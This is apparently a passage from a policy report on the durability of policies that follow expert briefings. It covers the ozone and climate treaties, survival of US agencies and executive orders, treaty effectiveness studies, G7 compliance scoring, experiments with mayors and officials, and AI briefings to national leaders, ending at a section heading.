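Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions target by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next target, so it could demand an easier one to cancel out this penalty. It could also miss the target again.

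The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in both CFCs and products containing them. A hypothetical game with ten countries shows how these restrictions work together with the fund for poorer members.

Suppose ten countries can each cut their use of a harmful chemical at a cost of 5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. If they all cut, each pays 5 and gains 10. But a country gets back only 1 from its own cut, whatever the others do, so each government does better by not cutting, and nobody cuts. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

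Now suppose that treaty members trade the chemical only with each other, and that trade with each partner is worth 1. A country that joins gains the members as trading partners, loses the countries still outside, and bears a net cost of 4 from its own cut.

| Other countries already in | Change in trade from joining | Net cost of cutting | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 4 | No |
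| 3 | −3 | 4 | No |
| 6 | +3 | 4 | No |
| 7 | +5 | 4 | Yes |
| 9 | +9 | 4 | Yes |

Once seven countries have joined the treaty, each remaining country does better by joining, and once eight have joined, no member does better by leaving. But the trade rule cannot get the treaty started, because the first countries to join would lose most of their trading partners.

Suppose six of the countries are much more exposed to the damage, so that every cut is worth 6 to each of them. They will make cuts regardless of what the others do, as Sunstein's figures suggest the United States would have done, and they can found the treaty together. Each of the other four would still lose 1 by joining. If the founders pay one of them slightly more than 1, it joins, and the remaining three then join without payment. Without the trade rule, the founders would have to pay each of the four slightly more than 4,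 or over 16 in total.

India's decision in 1992 looks much like that of the seventh country. India had planned to expand CFC production but joined as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the change, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund.

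Barrett points out that members never had to impose the trade restrictions. Other countries believed the threat because members had a good reason to carry it out, which was to stop CFC factories from moving abroad.

The game becomes more like climate change if the cost of a cut rises from 5 to 30. Each cut is still worth 40 to the ten countries together, so they would all be better off if they could agree on cuts and share the costs. But even an exposed country now loses 24 by cutting, and the trade rule is worth at most 9 to it, so no country joins. Members could threaten to stop all trade with outsiders, but this would hurt members too, so outsiders might not believe the threat.

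A climate treaty would also have trouble deciding which goods to restrict. Two identical steel beams can have very different emissions, depending on how their factories got electricity. Members of the Montreal Protocol once planned to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped the idea when experts judged it impracticable. Barrett adds that poorer countries might see such restrictions as unfair and retaliate.

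Some economists doubt that even the Montreal Protocol changed much, since many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than it required and might have done so anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did have an effect. Early cuts are also weak evidence against an effect, because firms that expect a ban have good reason to switch before it starts.

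### What two cases can show

Sunstein warns that he has "only two data points". The treaties differ in cost, substitutes, industry support, trade rules, payments and the length of their commitments, and nearly all of these differences favour Montreal. Two treaties are too few to show how much each difference contributed. The accounts are also not fully independent, since Sunstein took his American figures for Montreal from a book by Barrett.

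Ozone and climate policy both had expert networks, authoritative assessments and interested heads of government, and both began with a general convention to which governments later added a protocol. None of these shared features can explain on its own why ozone policy lasted while climate policy struggled, although the ozone treaty might have failed without them.

Comparing more countries helps to separate the effect of costs from that of politics. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* covers four jurisdictions that ratified Kyoto and two that did not, and considers elections, political institutions and leaders' own convictions as well as costs. Canada is the most interesting case because its target was about as demanding as the American one. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien ratified the treaty in 2002 without needing the two-thirds Senate vote required of an American president. By Barrett's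 figures, Canada's emissions in 2005 were 25% above the 1990 level, while its target was 6% below it. In 2011 a later government announced that it would withdraw. Chrétien's decision brought Canada into the treaty but did not ensure that it would comply or stay.

The four accounts agree more than their emphases suggest. Haas treats DuPont as central, Sunstein says that the 1986 and 1988 assessments helped prepare the way for Montreal, and Barrett accepts that ozone was an unusually easy case. They mainly disagree about whether cheap substitutes made the treaty possible or resulted from it. Both are probably true, since DuPont had made progress on substitutes by 1986 but wanted a worldwide market before committing to them.

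### Conditions for a lasting treaty

Together, these accounts suggest seven questions to ask about any new technology, including AI:

| Question | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Have scientists from the main countries published a joint assessment that those governments accept, before the negotiations? | Yes, in 1986 | Yes, in 1990 and 1995 |
| Do the countries that produce most of the risk expect to gain more than they pay? | Yes for the US, even acting alone | No for the US |
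| Can engineers, including some from industry, name replacements for the main uses and say when they will be ready? | Partly in 1987, mostly by 1992 | No |
| Does at least one leading company expect to profit from the rules? | Yes | Few did |
| Can members detect a breach, and does staying out or cheating cost a country more than complying? | Mostly | No |
| Is there regular money for countries that would otherwise lose by joining? | From 1990 | Only limited payments for projects |
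| Do the rules continue without renewal, and can members tighten them without a new treaty? | Yes | No, the targets lasted five years |

The Montreal Protocol met only some of these conditions when governments signed it, but its procedure for revising the rules helped members meet most of the others within five years. A weak treaty with a good revision procedure may therefore be worth signing, provided the countries with the most influence over the risk also expect to gain from stricter rules.

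## How long agencies, executive orders and international commitments last

Two treaties are too few to show how often policies last, but researchers have also compiled data on hundreds of agencies, thousands of executive orders and dozens of treaties. None of these datasets records whether a scientist briefed the leader, so they are evidence only about the last step, whether a policy survives and works once an agency, order or treaty is in place.

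### Reading a survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of a group that still exists at each age. Calculating it takes more than counting closures, because some members are still open when the study ends and their full lifespans are unknown. Statisticians call these cases censored.

Suppose a researcher follows 100 government offices. Sixty last at least eight years, but 30 of those opened eight years before the study ended, so she can follow only the other 30 for longer.

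| Age in years | Offices she can observe | Closures | Hazard rate | Share surviving to the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 to 8 | 80 | 20 | 25% | 60% |
| 8 to 12 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 40% |

The hazard rate is the chance that an office open at the start of a period closes during it. Multiplying the chances of surviving each period (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.67) gives a twelve-year survival rate of 40%. Simply counting closures, 50 among 100 offices, would suggest that half survive.

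If a statute halved the hazard rate in every period, 66% of the offices would reach twelve years instead of 40%.

### How often American agencies close

The political scientist David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the US government's official directory to identify 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Of these, 251 had closed by the end of 1997, which is 59%, though the paper gives 62%. An influential 1976 study had suggested that agencies almost never close, but it covered only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so it missed any that were created and closed between those years.

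The agencies Lewis studied closed at an average rate of about 3.9% a year. If that rate were constant, roughly two thirds would last ten years, compared with nine in ten federal spending programmes.

Elections were one of the main dangers to agencies. An agency's hazard rate was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The rate was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, since closing an agency usually requires both. When control of both passed from one party to the other, the rate more than tripled.

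Agencies that Congress had created by statute were about half as likely to close as those that presidents or departments had set up themselves. In a second study of nearly the same agencies, Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated that a statute raised the chance of surviving fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points. He also examined ways of insulating an agency from the president:

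- Agencies exempt from the White House budget office's normal review had close to a 60% chance of surviving fifty years, against 20% for the others.
- Agencies whose leaders had to come from both parties were more than twice as likely to survive fifty years.
- Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had about a 35% chance, against 25%. This was the weakest of the results.

Other things being equal, agencies run by a single administrator were about three times as likely to last fifty years as those run by a commission.

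Lewis argues that insulated agencies make policies close to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to close them. He had no measure of agencies' policies, so he had to assume they were close. The groups were also small, with only 39 agencies exempt from budget review. And supporters strong enough to win an agency special protection are probably strong enough to defend it later. Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency did and for divided government when it began, but he acknowledged that he could not measure support from the people it served, which Patashnik thinks matters most for reforms.

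### What counts as a closure

These numbers depend heavily on definitions. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, even if most of its staff carried on elsewhere. But an agency's functions usually survive it. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Lewis's 59% therefore overstates how often policies end.

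*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) compares twelve studies of agency survival, in which the share of agencies that closed ranges from 37% to 75%. Some researchers count a change of name as the end of an agency, while others count only outright abolition. The share also depends on how long a study follows its agencies. The 75% comes from a study that followed New Deal agencies for so long that its yearly closure rate was less than half that of another study, in which 39% had closed.

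The twelve studies also differ on whether distance from the president helps an agency survive. Lewis found that it does, but another team found that it hurt an agency's chances for the first six years and helped only afterwards. The findings on other factors are more consistent. Where age, a legal basis or a regulatory role made a difference, it made agencies last longer, and a change of government usually made closures more likely. Kuipers and her colleagues propose that researchers stop describing agencies as living or dying and instead record every transition, such as a merger or a change of name, so that later researchers can apply their own definitions.

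Lewis left out purely advisory bodies and offices too small for the directory, probably including ones such as the White House pandemic directorate. Scientific briefings often lead to these kinds of body. In the review by Kuipers and colleagues, two of the three studies that tested advisory bodies found that they closed more often than other agencies, and the third found no clear difference. Lewis's figures therefore probably overstate how long an office lasts when a leader sets it up after hearing from scientists.

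### Which executive orders presidents revoke

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied survival analysis to American executive orders from 1937 to 2013. She found evidence that an order is more likely to be revoked when the sitting president disagrees with the one who signed it. She also found evidence that orders last longer if the president who signed them faced a hostile Congress, which she had expected because such presidents would have to choose more moderate policies.

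In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) corrected her data and extended it to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents had revoked about a quarter of them. An order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued when one party controlled both branches.

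Thrower attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president because she recorded them by year and some presidents took office mid-year. Correcting this and other errors left her results much the same. The choice of control variables mattered more and could change her estimates for control of Congress from positive to negative. Lowande and Poznansky report in their supplement that the result for disagreement between presidents was the most robust.

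The figure of three quarters overstates how durable executive orders are. Many orders are routine, and many others stay on the books after they stop having any effect. In 1986 Ronald Reagan used a single order to revoke more than 360 that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These made up about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Orders that the parties fight over can be short-lived. In 1992 George H. W. Bush told federal contractors to inform workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*.

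Lowande and Poznansky's main argument is that some orders last because their results are hard to undo. They compared orders that released, moved, altered or assigned government property or staff with all other orders. Presidents revoked 21% of the first group and 30% of the second. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled grenade launchers, tracked armoured vehicles and some other military equipment from local police forces. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped most of the recalled equipment.

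Until the early 1950s most executive orders had direct effects, but since the Reagan years only about one in five has. Orders without direct effects are more fragile. They include orders that set up a commission or ask for recommendations, and most instructions to agencies to write rules. Such instructions made up much of Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

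Governments seldom leave treaties, so researchers have mostly asked whether treaties work. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a synthesis of studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. They searched 11 databases and about 24,000 records, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 such studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

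Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better, perhaps because large meetings weaken the text to reach agreement.

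The finding on enforcement fits the Montreal Protocol, whose members threatened to restrict trade with non-members. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published plan, had listed enforcement and policy field among the planned comparisons, which left the team less room than usual to pick out a convenient result.

A stronger objection to the averages is that they measure how confident researchers can be that a treaty had an effect, and reveal little about the size of that effect. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty that cuts pollution by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, scores 4, while a treaty that cuts it by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, scores only 2.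 Trade treaties may have an advantage on this measure because governments keep detailed records of trade.

Countries choose which treaties to join, so studies of treaties also face the selection problem. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, but it is hard to believe that signing it was the cause. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. Treaties that nearly every country has joined are hard to test because few non-members remain for comparison. Selection may also explain the enforcement result, since governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply.

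Poirier and Hoffman call for better evidence and acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously. The evidence suggests that signing a treaty outside trade and finance does not usually bring a large, easily visible change, but some individual treaties may work very well.

Studies found that international agreements had larger effects when they were signed than after they were ratified or entered into force. Poirier thinks that the attention and contact between governments during negotiations may matter more than the law that follows. Another possibility is that governments sign after they have begun to change their policies.

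Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argued in *Nature* in 2025 that many environmental treaties were designed for more manageable problems and now suffer from "institutional paralysis", with many meetings and little result, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. Talks on a plastics treaty had collapsed that August. Their argument is about institutions and does not include a new statistical estimate.

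### Scoring the G7's promises

Summit declarations usually have no legal force, but since 1996 the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has reported annually on whether leaders keep their promises. Its analysts give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. They convert the average to a percentage, so an average of 0 becomes 50%.

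G7 members scored 80% for compliance with the commitments they made at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, according to the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). They had scored 92% for the 2024 summit and 96% for 2023. Two commitments on AI, to help small firms adopt it and to use it in energy systems, each scored 88%.

The 80% score counts partial compliance as half, so it is higher than the share of commitments that governments fully kept. The report's grid scores eight members on twenty commitments. Of these 160 scores, 106 record full compliance, 45 partial compliance and 9 failure, so members fully complied about two thirds of the time. A group of governments that started work on every commitment and finished none would score 50%.

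The analysts also assessed only 20 of the summit's 148 commitments, and they score governments on what they do, not on the results. One commitment was to prepare people, including women and disadvantaged communities, for jobs in quantum technology. Canada received full marks, but van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's evidence includes a grant of about 656,000 Canadian dollars to help women with episodic disabilities at work, and funding for a general youth employment scheme. The Canadian government might well have funded both without the summit.

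G7 leaders can improve their scores by promising things that are easy to do, and the record on AI may reflect this. According to Scott's *G7 France*, they made 70 commitments on AI, quantum and other digital technology in 2025, the most so far, and about two thirds concerned AI. Members have averaged 74% on the 22 digital commitments assessed so far, slightly below the 78% average for all subjects.

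*G7 France* reports that G7 members have scored an average of 74% on climate commitments, even though the United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice. The scoring period lasts about a year, so the scores cannot show whether a policy survives a change of leader.

The June 2026 summit at Evian, France, devoted a smaller share of its commitments to digital subjects than the 47% at Kananaskis. But *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies joined a working session with the leaders. The leaders agreed to share data on AI models and to work towards common standards for assessing them. The first compliance scores for Evian are due around the turn of the year, when the G7 presidency changes hands. Under the group's usual rules, a government could earn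 half marks for work in progress on such a promise, even if no common standard ever followed.

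## Experiments on whether officials act on evidence they are shown

In an experiment, researchers decide which officials hear the evidence and can compare them with similar officials who do not. This lets them link a policy to a briefing, which is not possible with the survival data.

### What random assignment adds

In the invented example of 100 leaders, briefed leaders seemed nearly three times as likely to act because most of them already wanted to. If the 40 leaders to brief had been chosen at random, about 16 would have been inclined to act and 24 would not. If inclined and uninclined leaders had each acted at the same rates as before, 34% of the briefed group and 34% of the unbriefed group would have acted. The rates should be equal because the example assumes that briefings have no effect.

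Researchers cannot run these experiments on prime ministers, partly because there are too few of them. If a briefing raised the share of leaders who adopt a policy from 32% to 42%, an experiment would need about 360 leaders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The United Nations has only 193 member states. The best experiments have therefore used mayors, civil servants and legislators' offices.

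### Briefing Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a study in Brazil, is the closest test of briefing a chief executive. Voters in each of Brazil's 5,570 municipalities directly elect a mayor, who has a lot of control over local schools, health services and taxes.

In October and November 2016, newly elected and re-elected mayors went to a convention in Brasília before their four-year terms began in January. An experiment covered 1,818 of them, all from municipalities with 5,000 to 100,000 people. The researchers picked 881 at random and invited them by email and text message to an optional session on raising tax revenue. The other 937 received no invitation but could attend the rest of the convention.

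The session lasted 45 minutes, including 15 for questions. A Brazilian instructor explained how researchers measure a policy's effect, then presented studies of letters reminding people to pay their taxes. The main estimate was that such letters raise compliance by 12%. She showed a template letter that gave the deadline, mentioned fines and audits, and pointed out that most people pay on time. Mayors took home a printed summary.

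Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached at least one official in 81% of them. About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and they may have been keen enough to adopt the letters anyway. The researchers therefore compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones and divided the difference in adoption by the difference in attendance. Adoption differed by about 4 percentage points, which divided by 0.38 gives an estimated effect of roughly 10 points for mayors who attended. This assumes that the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away. The researchers later emailed absent mayors a link to the summary, but few opened it.

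The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and about 21 points. But tax officials, who had little reason to flatter the researchers, reported almost the same increase as the mayors. Officials' estimates of how well the letters work were also closer to the research in municipalities whose mayors had attended, so the information had spread from the mayors to their staff.

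It is less clear that mayors acted because of the research findings. Some may only have learned that reminder letters exist, and others might have responded just as well to a recommendation without evidence. Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out either possibility, although a third of municipalities already used reminders, so the idea was not obscure. The session had no effect on whether municipalities offered financial incentives for paying taxes, which suggests that it did more than make mayors think about tax.

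The result applies only to mayors who would attend when invited. They were younger and more likely to have been to university than the rest, and the experiment gives no estimate for the 62% who did not attend. Similarly, the heads of government who most need a warning may not attend briefings.

### How officials change their beliefs

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues worked with 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the results of a study from Colombia, Jamaica or the United States. On average, officials were willing to give up about $36 worth of tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to see the results. Most then received the results free, whatever they had offered.

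After seeing a study, officials moved on average about a third of the way from their own estimate to the study's, and about a quarter did not move at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but far less than the difference in size warranted. The Colombian study was almost eleven times as large as the Jamaican one, so on simple assumptions it deserved about eleven times the weight relative to officials' prior beliefs, but they gave it 1.8 times the weight. They did not favour results from poorer countries, which might have seemed more relevant to Brazil.

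Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials believed good news more readily than bad. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, did find such a bias. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff. Senior leaders often rely on briefings from people like these.

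Participants first assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, such as payments to families who keep their children in school. The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of them, though they knew less about the programmes. Participants then saw invented results, randomly set two points better or worse than they had expected, with wide, narrow or no margins of error.

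People changed their beliefs more in response to good results than bad ones and paid too little attention to margins of error. In a simulation based on these biases, someone who read six studies would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The biased reader's range of likely effects would be about a third too narrow. Researchers showed much the same biases as policymakers. The evidence for both biases is somewhat fragile. The preference for good news was no longer statistically significant when Vivalt and Coville counted only people whose estimates moved towards the new result without overshooting it. In their main tests, the neglect of margins of error was significant only in that group.

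Participants did respond to uncertainty in another part of the study. There, 308 of them divided a small sum of real money among cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide margins of error put 8.4 percentage points less of the money into cash payments and 5.7 points more into research.

Both experiments used evidence about how well a programme works, while a scientific briefing usually warns of a danger. If the same bias applied to dangers, leaders would believe reassuring findings more readily than alarming ones, but neither experiment tested this. Vivalt and Coville also found that people handled uncertainty better when they saw a study's sample size instead of a margin of error. That is useful for presenting a drug trial, but a forecast of an unprecedented accident has no sample size.

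### Training officials to judge evidence

If officials misread studies, teaching them statistics might help. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) tested this in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, working at an elite academy in Pakistan with nearly all of one year's entrants to the senior civil service. About 200 of the some 15,000 people who sit the entrance exam each year win places. The paper calls the participants deputy ministers, but they were at the start of their careers.

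A lottery gave each trainee either *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to telling causes from correlations, or a self-help book. Each group then watched lectures by its book's author, wrote graded essays and joined an online discussion. The course counted for 5% of the trainees' graduation requirements.

Four to six months later, the statistics group scored between 0.5 and 0.8 of a standard deviation higher in the academy's exams on research methods and public policy. They were also willing to spend about four times as much public money as the other group on a randomised trial, and half as much on a study that showed only a correlation.

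In the most relevant test, trainees chose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs, a decision that officials in Pakistan faced at the time. They then read a summary of a randomised trial that found long-term benefits from deworming, and chose again. In the statistics group, support for deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The other group showed no such shift, and some of its members moved away from the evidence. The researchers had hinted that they preferred the computer labs, to reduce the chance that trainees would choose deworming just to please them.

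The training led officials to follow a trial's findings, which is an improvement only if those findings are right, and researchers still disagree about how much mass deworming helps. The officials' choice was also an exercise, and no real budget depended on it. The public registry entry for this and a second experiment (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022) dates from sixteen months after the working paper, so it cannot show which outcomes the team planned to measure before it saw the results.

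Crowley and colleagues (2021) tested a more personal approach in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. They randomly assigned US congressional offices to a programme that connected staff with researchers on child and family policy. Staff in those offices then rated research as more useful for understanding issues, and the bills their members introduced drew on research more often. Congress is closer to national politics than a mayors' convention, but the finding is about introduced bills, most of which never become law.

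### Why US cities ignored their own results

An official who believes a finding may still do nothing about it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government. Each trial tested a message to residents, such as a letter, email or text asking people to pay an overdue fine. In 21 trials the city was rewording a message it already sent, and in the other 52 the message was new. On average, the tested messages raised the response rate by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

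Conditions strongly favored the use of these results. The cities had helped design the messages, their lawyers had already approved them, and the consultants had presented the findings to city leaders. But when the researchers contacted the cities in 2021 and 2022, only 20 of the 73 trials had led to any further use of the tested wording. The researchers had also asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar consultancies, to predict the results, and DellaVigna and colleagues' policy brief gives some of these forecasts.

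| Trials | Forecast adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| All 73 | 32% | 27% |
| Third with the smallest effects | 13% | 17% |
| Third with the largest effects | 49% | 38% |
| City had not sent such a message before | 30% | 12% |
| City already sent a similar message | 41% | 67% |

Cities were somewhat more likely to adopt wording that had worked well, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. They were also more likely to adopt changes to existing messages than to adopt new messages, and that difference was far too large to be due to chance. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to inertia. A city that already sends a yearly tax letter has staff and a schedule for it, so changing the words is easy. When the trial created the message, nobody had the job of sending it again. In every case where a city failed to adopt a new message, it had stopped sending anything.

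The trials assigned residents at random, but which cities already had a letter was not random, and departments that already wrote to residents might have been better run. The researchers compared departments within the same city, and the gap remained. It was about the same for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage does not explain it.

Evidence seemed to matter more where a routine already existed. Among the 21 trials that changed an existing message, cities adopted 90% of the versions with a clear positive effect and 45% of the others. This comparison is very small, but it fits the broader pattern. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was much more persuasive in municipalities that already sent letters. However, another model fitted those data at least as well.

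When the researchers asked city staff what would help them adopt a successful message, staff said it would help most if decision-makers made it a priority. They ranked stronger evidence and reminders last. One official explained that evaluation was work on top of people's regular jobs, so they dropped it unless a manager expected it.

### From mayors to presidents

Tax reminders are unusually easy to adopt because they cost little, bring in money during the mayor's own term and have no organised opponents. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly for these reasons and warn that officials may respond less to evidence for a policy that is expensive or politically sensitive. Controls on a dangerous technology are usually both. Among the historical cases, the ozone treaty was most like the tax reminders, because it cost little relative to its benefits.

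Presidents also start with more information than the mayors did. Many of the mayors had probably never seen research on reminder letters, so one session could tell them something new. A president has advisers, agencies and lobbyists who often disagree and who supply more claims than anyone could check. Ronald Reagan chose among three options that his own cabinet had defended. No experiment has tested what a scientist adds in that situation.

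On the other hand, some leaders receive more than a 45-minute talk in a room of strangers. Margaret Thatcher, for example, discussed climate with Crispin Tickell over four years. A president can also order staff to overcome the kind of inertia that stopped the American cities. If evidence goes unused because leaders don't make it a priority, a briefing that persuades a leader to care about a problem could achieve more than one that only corrects a belief. The survey of city staff makes this a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it on a national leader.

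The experiments are therefore most informative about small steps inside an existing programme, such as adding one test to a safety inspection that already takes place. For a new agency or treaty, a single session would probably have a smaller effect than the 10 points found among mayors. There is even less evidence about AI. The closest trial in DellaVigna and colleagues' survey of the field gave AI training to 301 Pakistani officials and measured their support for using AI in policy, but did not test whether a warning about AI would lead them to regulate it.

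### How long researchers kept watching

Vivalt and Coville measured beliefs within minutes, and the Pakistani exams came within six months. The Brazilian interviews took place in 2018, when the mayors from the convention were still in their first term after it, so the interviews cannot show whether the letters continued under a new mayor. The American follow-up covered two to six years, but it counted a city as an adopter if the city had used the tested wording at any time after the trial, even if it had since stopped.

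The longest follow-up that DellaVigna and colleagues list is of a business study in which consultants taught 38 management practices to Indian textile firms. Nine years later, the plants were using 46% of the practices. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who ran the study, found that one of the main reasons firms gave for dropping a practice was that managers had left. The firms still had the same owners, who still wanted profits, so a government with a new leader from another party might well drop more.

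Hjort and colleagues could now run a better test cheaply by telephoning the municipalities again to find out whether those invited to the Brasília convention are still more likely to send reminders under different mayors. The convention was ten years ago this autumn, and Brazilian mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, so nobody who took office in January 2017 can have stayed continuously beyond the end of 2024. The researchers still have the list of who was invited. The difference between invited and uninvited municipalities might be hard to detect, since it was only about 4 points to begin with and the uninvited ones have had a decade to copy their neighbours.

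## AI briefings to national leaders and the bodies they set up

The evidence on AI briefings to national leaders comes from a small number of meetings, because no researcher has randomly assigned such briefings. Most accounts of these meetings come from the governments and companies involved. Seven of the meetings are especially prominent.

| Date | Leader | Independent scientists | Company heads |
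|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Xi Jinping, China | Gao Wen | None |
| 10 April 2023 | Fumio Kishida, Japan | None | Sam Altman (OpenAI) |
| 4 May 2023 | Joe Biden, who joined briefly | None | Altman, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google) |
| 24 May 2023 | Rishi Sunak, Britain | None | Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) |
| 20 June 2023 | Biden | Fei-Fei Li, Joy Buolamwini, Jennifer Doudna and others | None from the large AI developers |
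| 25 April 2025 | Xi | Zheng Nanning | None |
| 29 September 2026 | Donald Trump | None named | Amodei, Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk, Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and others |

Only the two Chinese sessions and Biden's June meeting are clearly scientific briefings. Hassabis and Amodei trained as scientists, but they met Sunak as heads of companies that wanted something from his government. Xi is not China's head of government, but he holds the power to decide, and the prime minister at the time sat on the committee that heard the lectures.

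### Britain: a taskforce that changed its purpose

Sunak's government had decided to set up an AI taskforce before he met the three company heads. It announced the taskforce in March 2023 in a review of foreign and defence policy, and on 24 April Sunak gave it £100 million. The taskforce's main purpose then was to build British expertise in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and to help public services use them.

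The joint statement after the 24 May meeting listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", a term the British government had not used about AI before. The participants wrote the statement, which is the main public record of the conversation, so outsiders cannot tell who raised the subject or how Sunak responded.

In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety and said that the three companies would give the government early access to their models for research. He also chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in April warning about a race to build "God-like AI". The taskforce concentrated on safety under him and became the AI Safety Institute in November.

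The meeting therefore cannot explain why the taskforce was created, but it may help explain why its purpose changed. Other influences were also strong that spring. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, and on 30 May hundreds of scientists and executives, including the three men who had met Sunak, signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

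Independent scientists had more influence inside the new body than at the meeting. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, joined the taskforce's advisory board, and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, became its research director. The taskforce also hired researchers from the companies, including Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI and became the institute's chief technology officer. In 2025 Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser. That gave the institute regular access to the prime minister, which a single meeting does not provide.

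The institute continued after Sunak's defeat in July 2024. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute, dropped some of its work on bias and free speech, and added a team on criminal misuse. Its annual budget was about £66 million in 2025, and the government promised £240 million for the following years in that June's spending review.

But the institute is a unit of the science department and was not set up by an act of Parliament. It tests models because companies agree to let it, and a minister could close it without a vote. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the companies that make the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

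ControlAI, a London campaign group that wants binding AI regulation, says it briefed more than 70 politicians between late 2024 and May 2025 to build support. About a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By December 2025, it reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had endorsed its call for regulation.

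The endorsers' names are public, but the number of endorsements the briefings caused is harder to determine. Politicians who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI may already be worried, and signing a statement carries much less political risk than voting against one's party. ControlAI could measure the briefings' effect by choosing at random which MPs to approach first and comparing them with the others a few months later.

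### The United States: one order revoked, another scaled down

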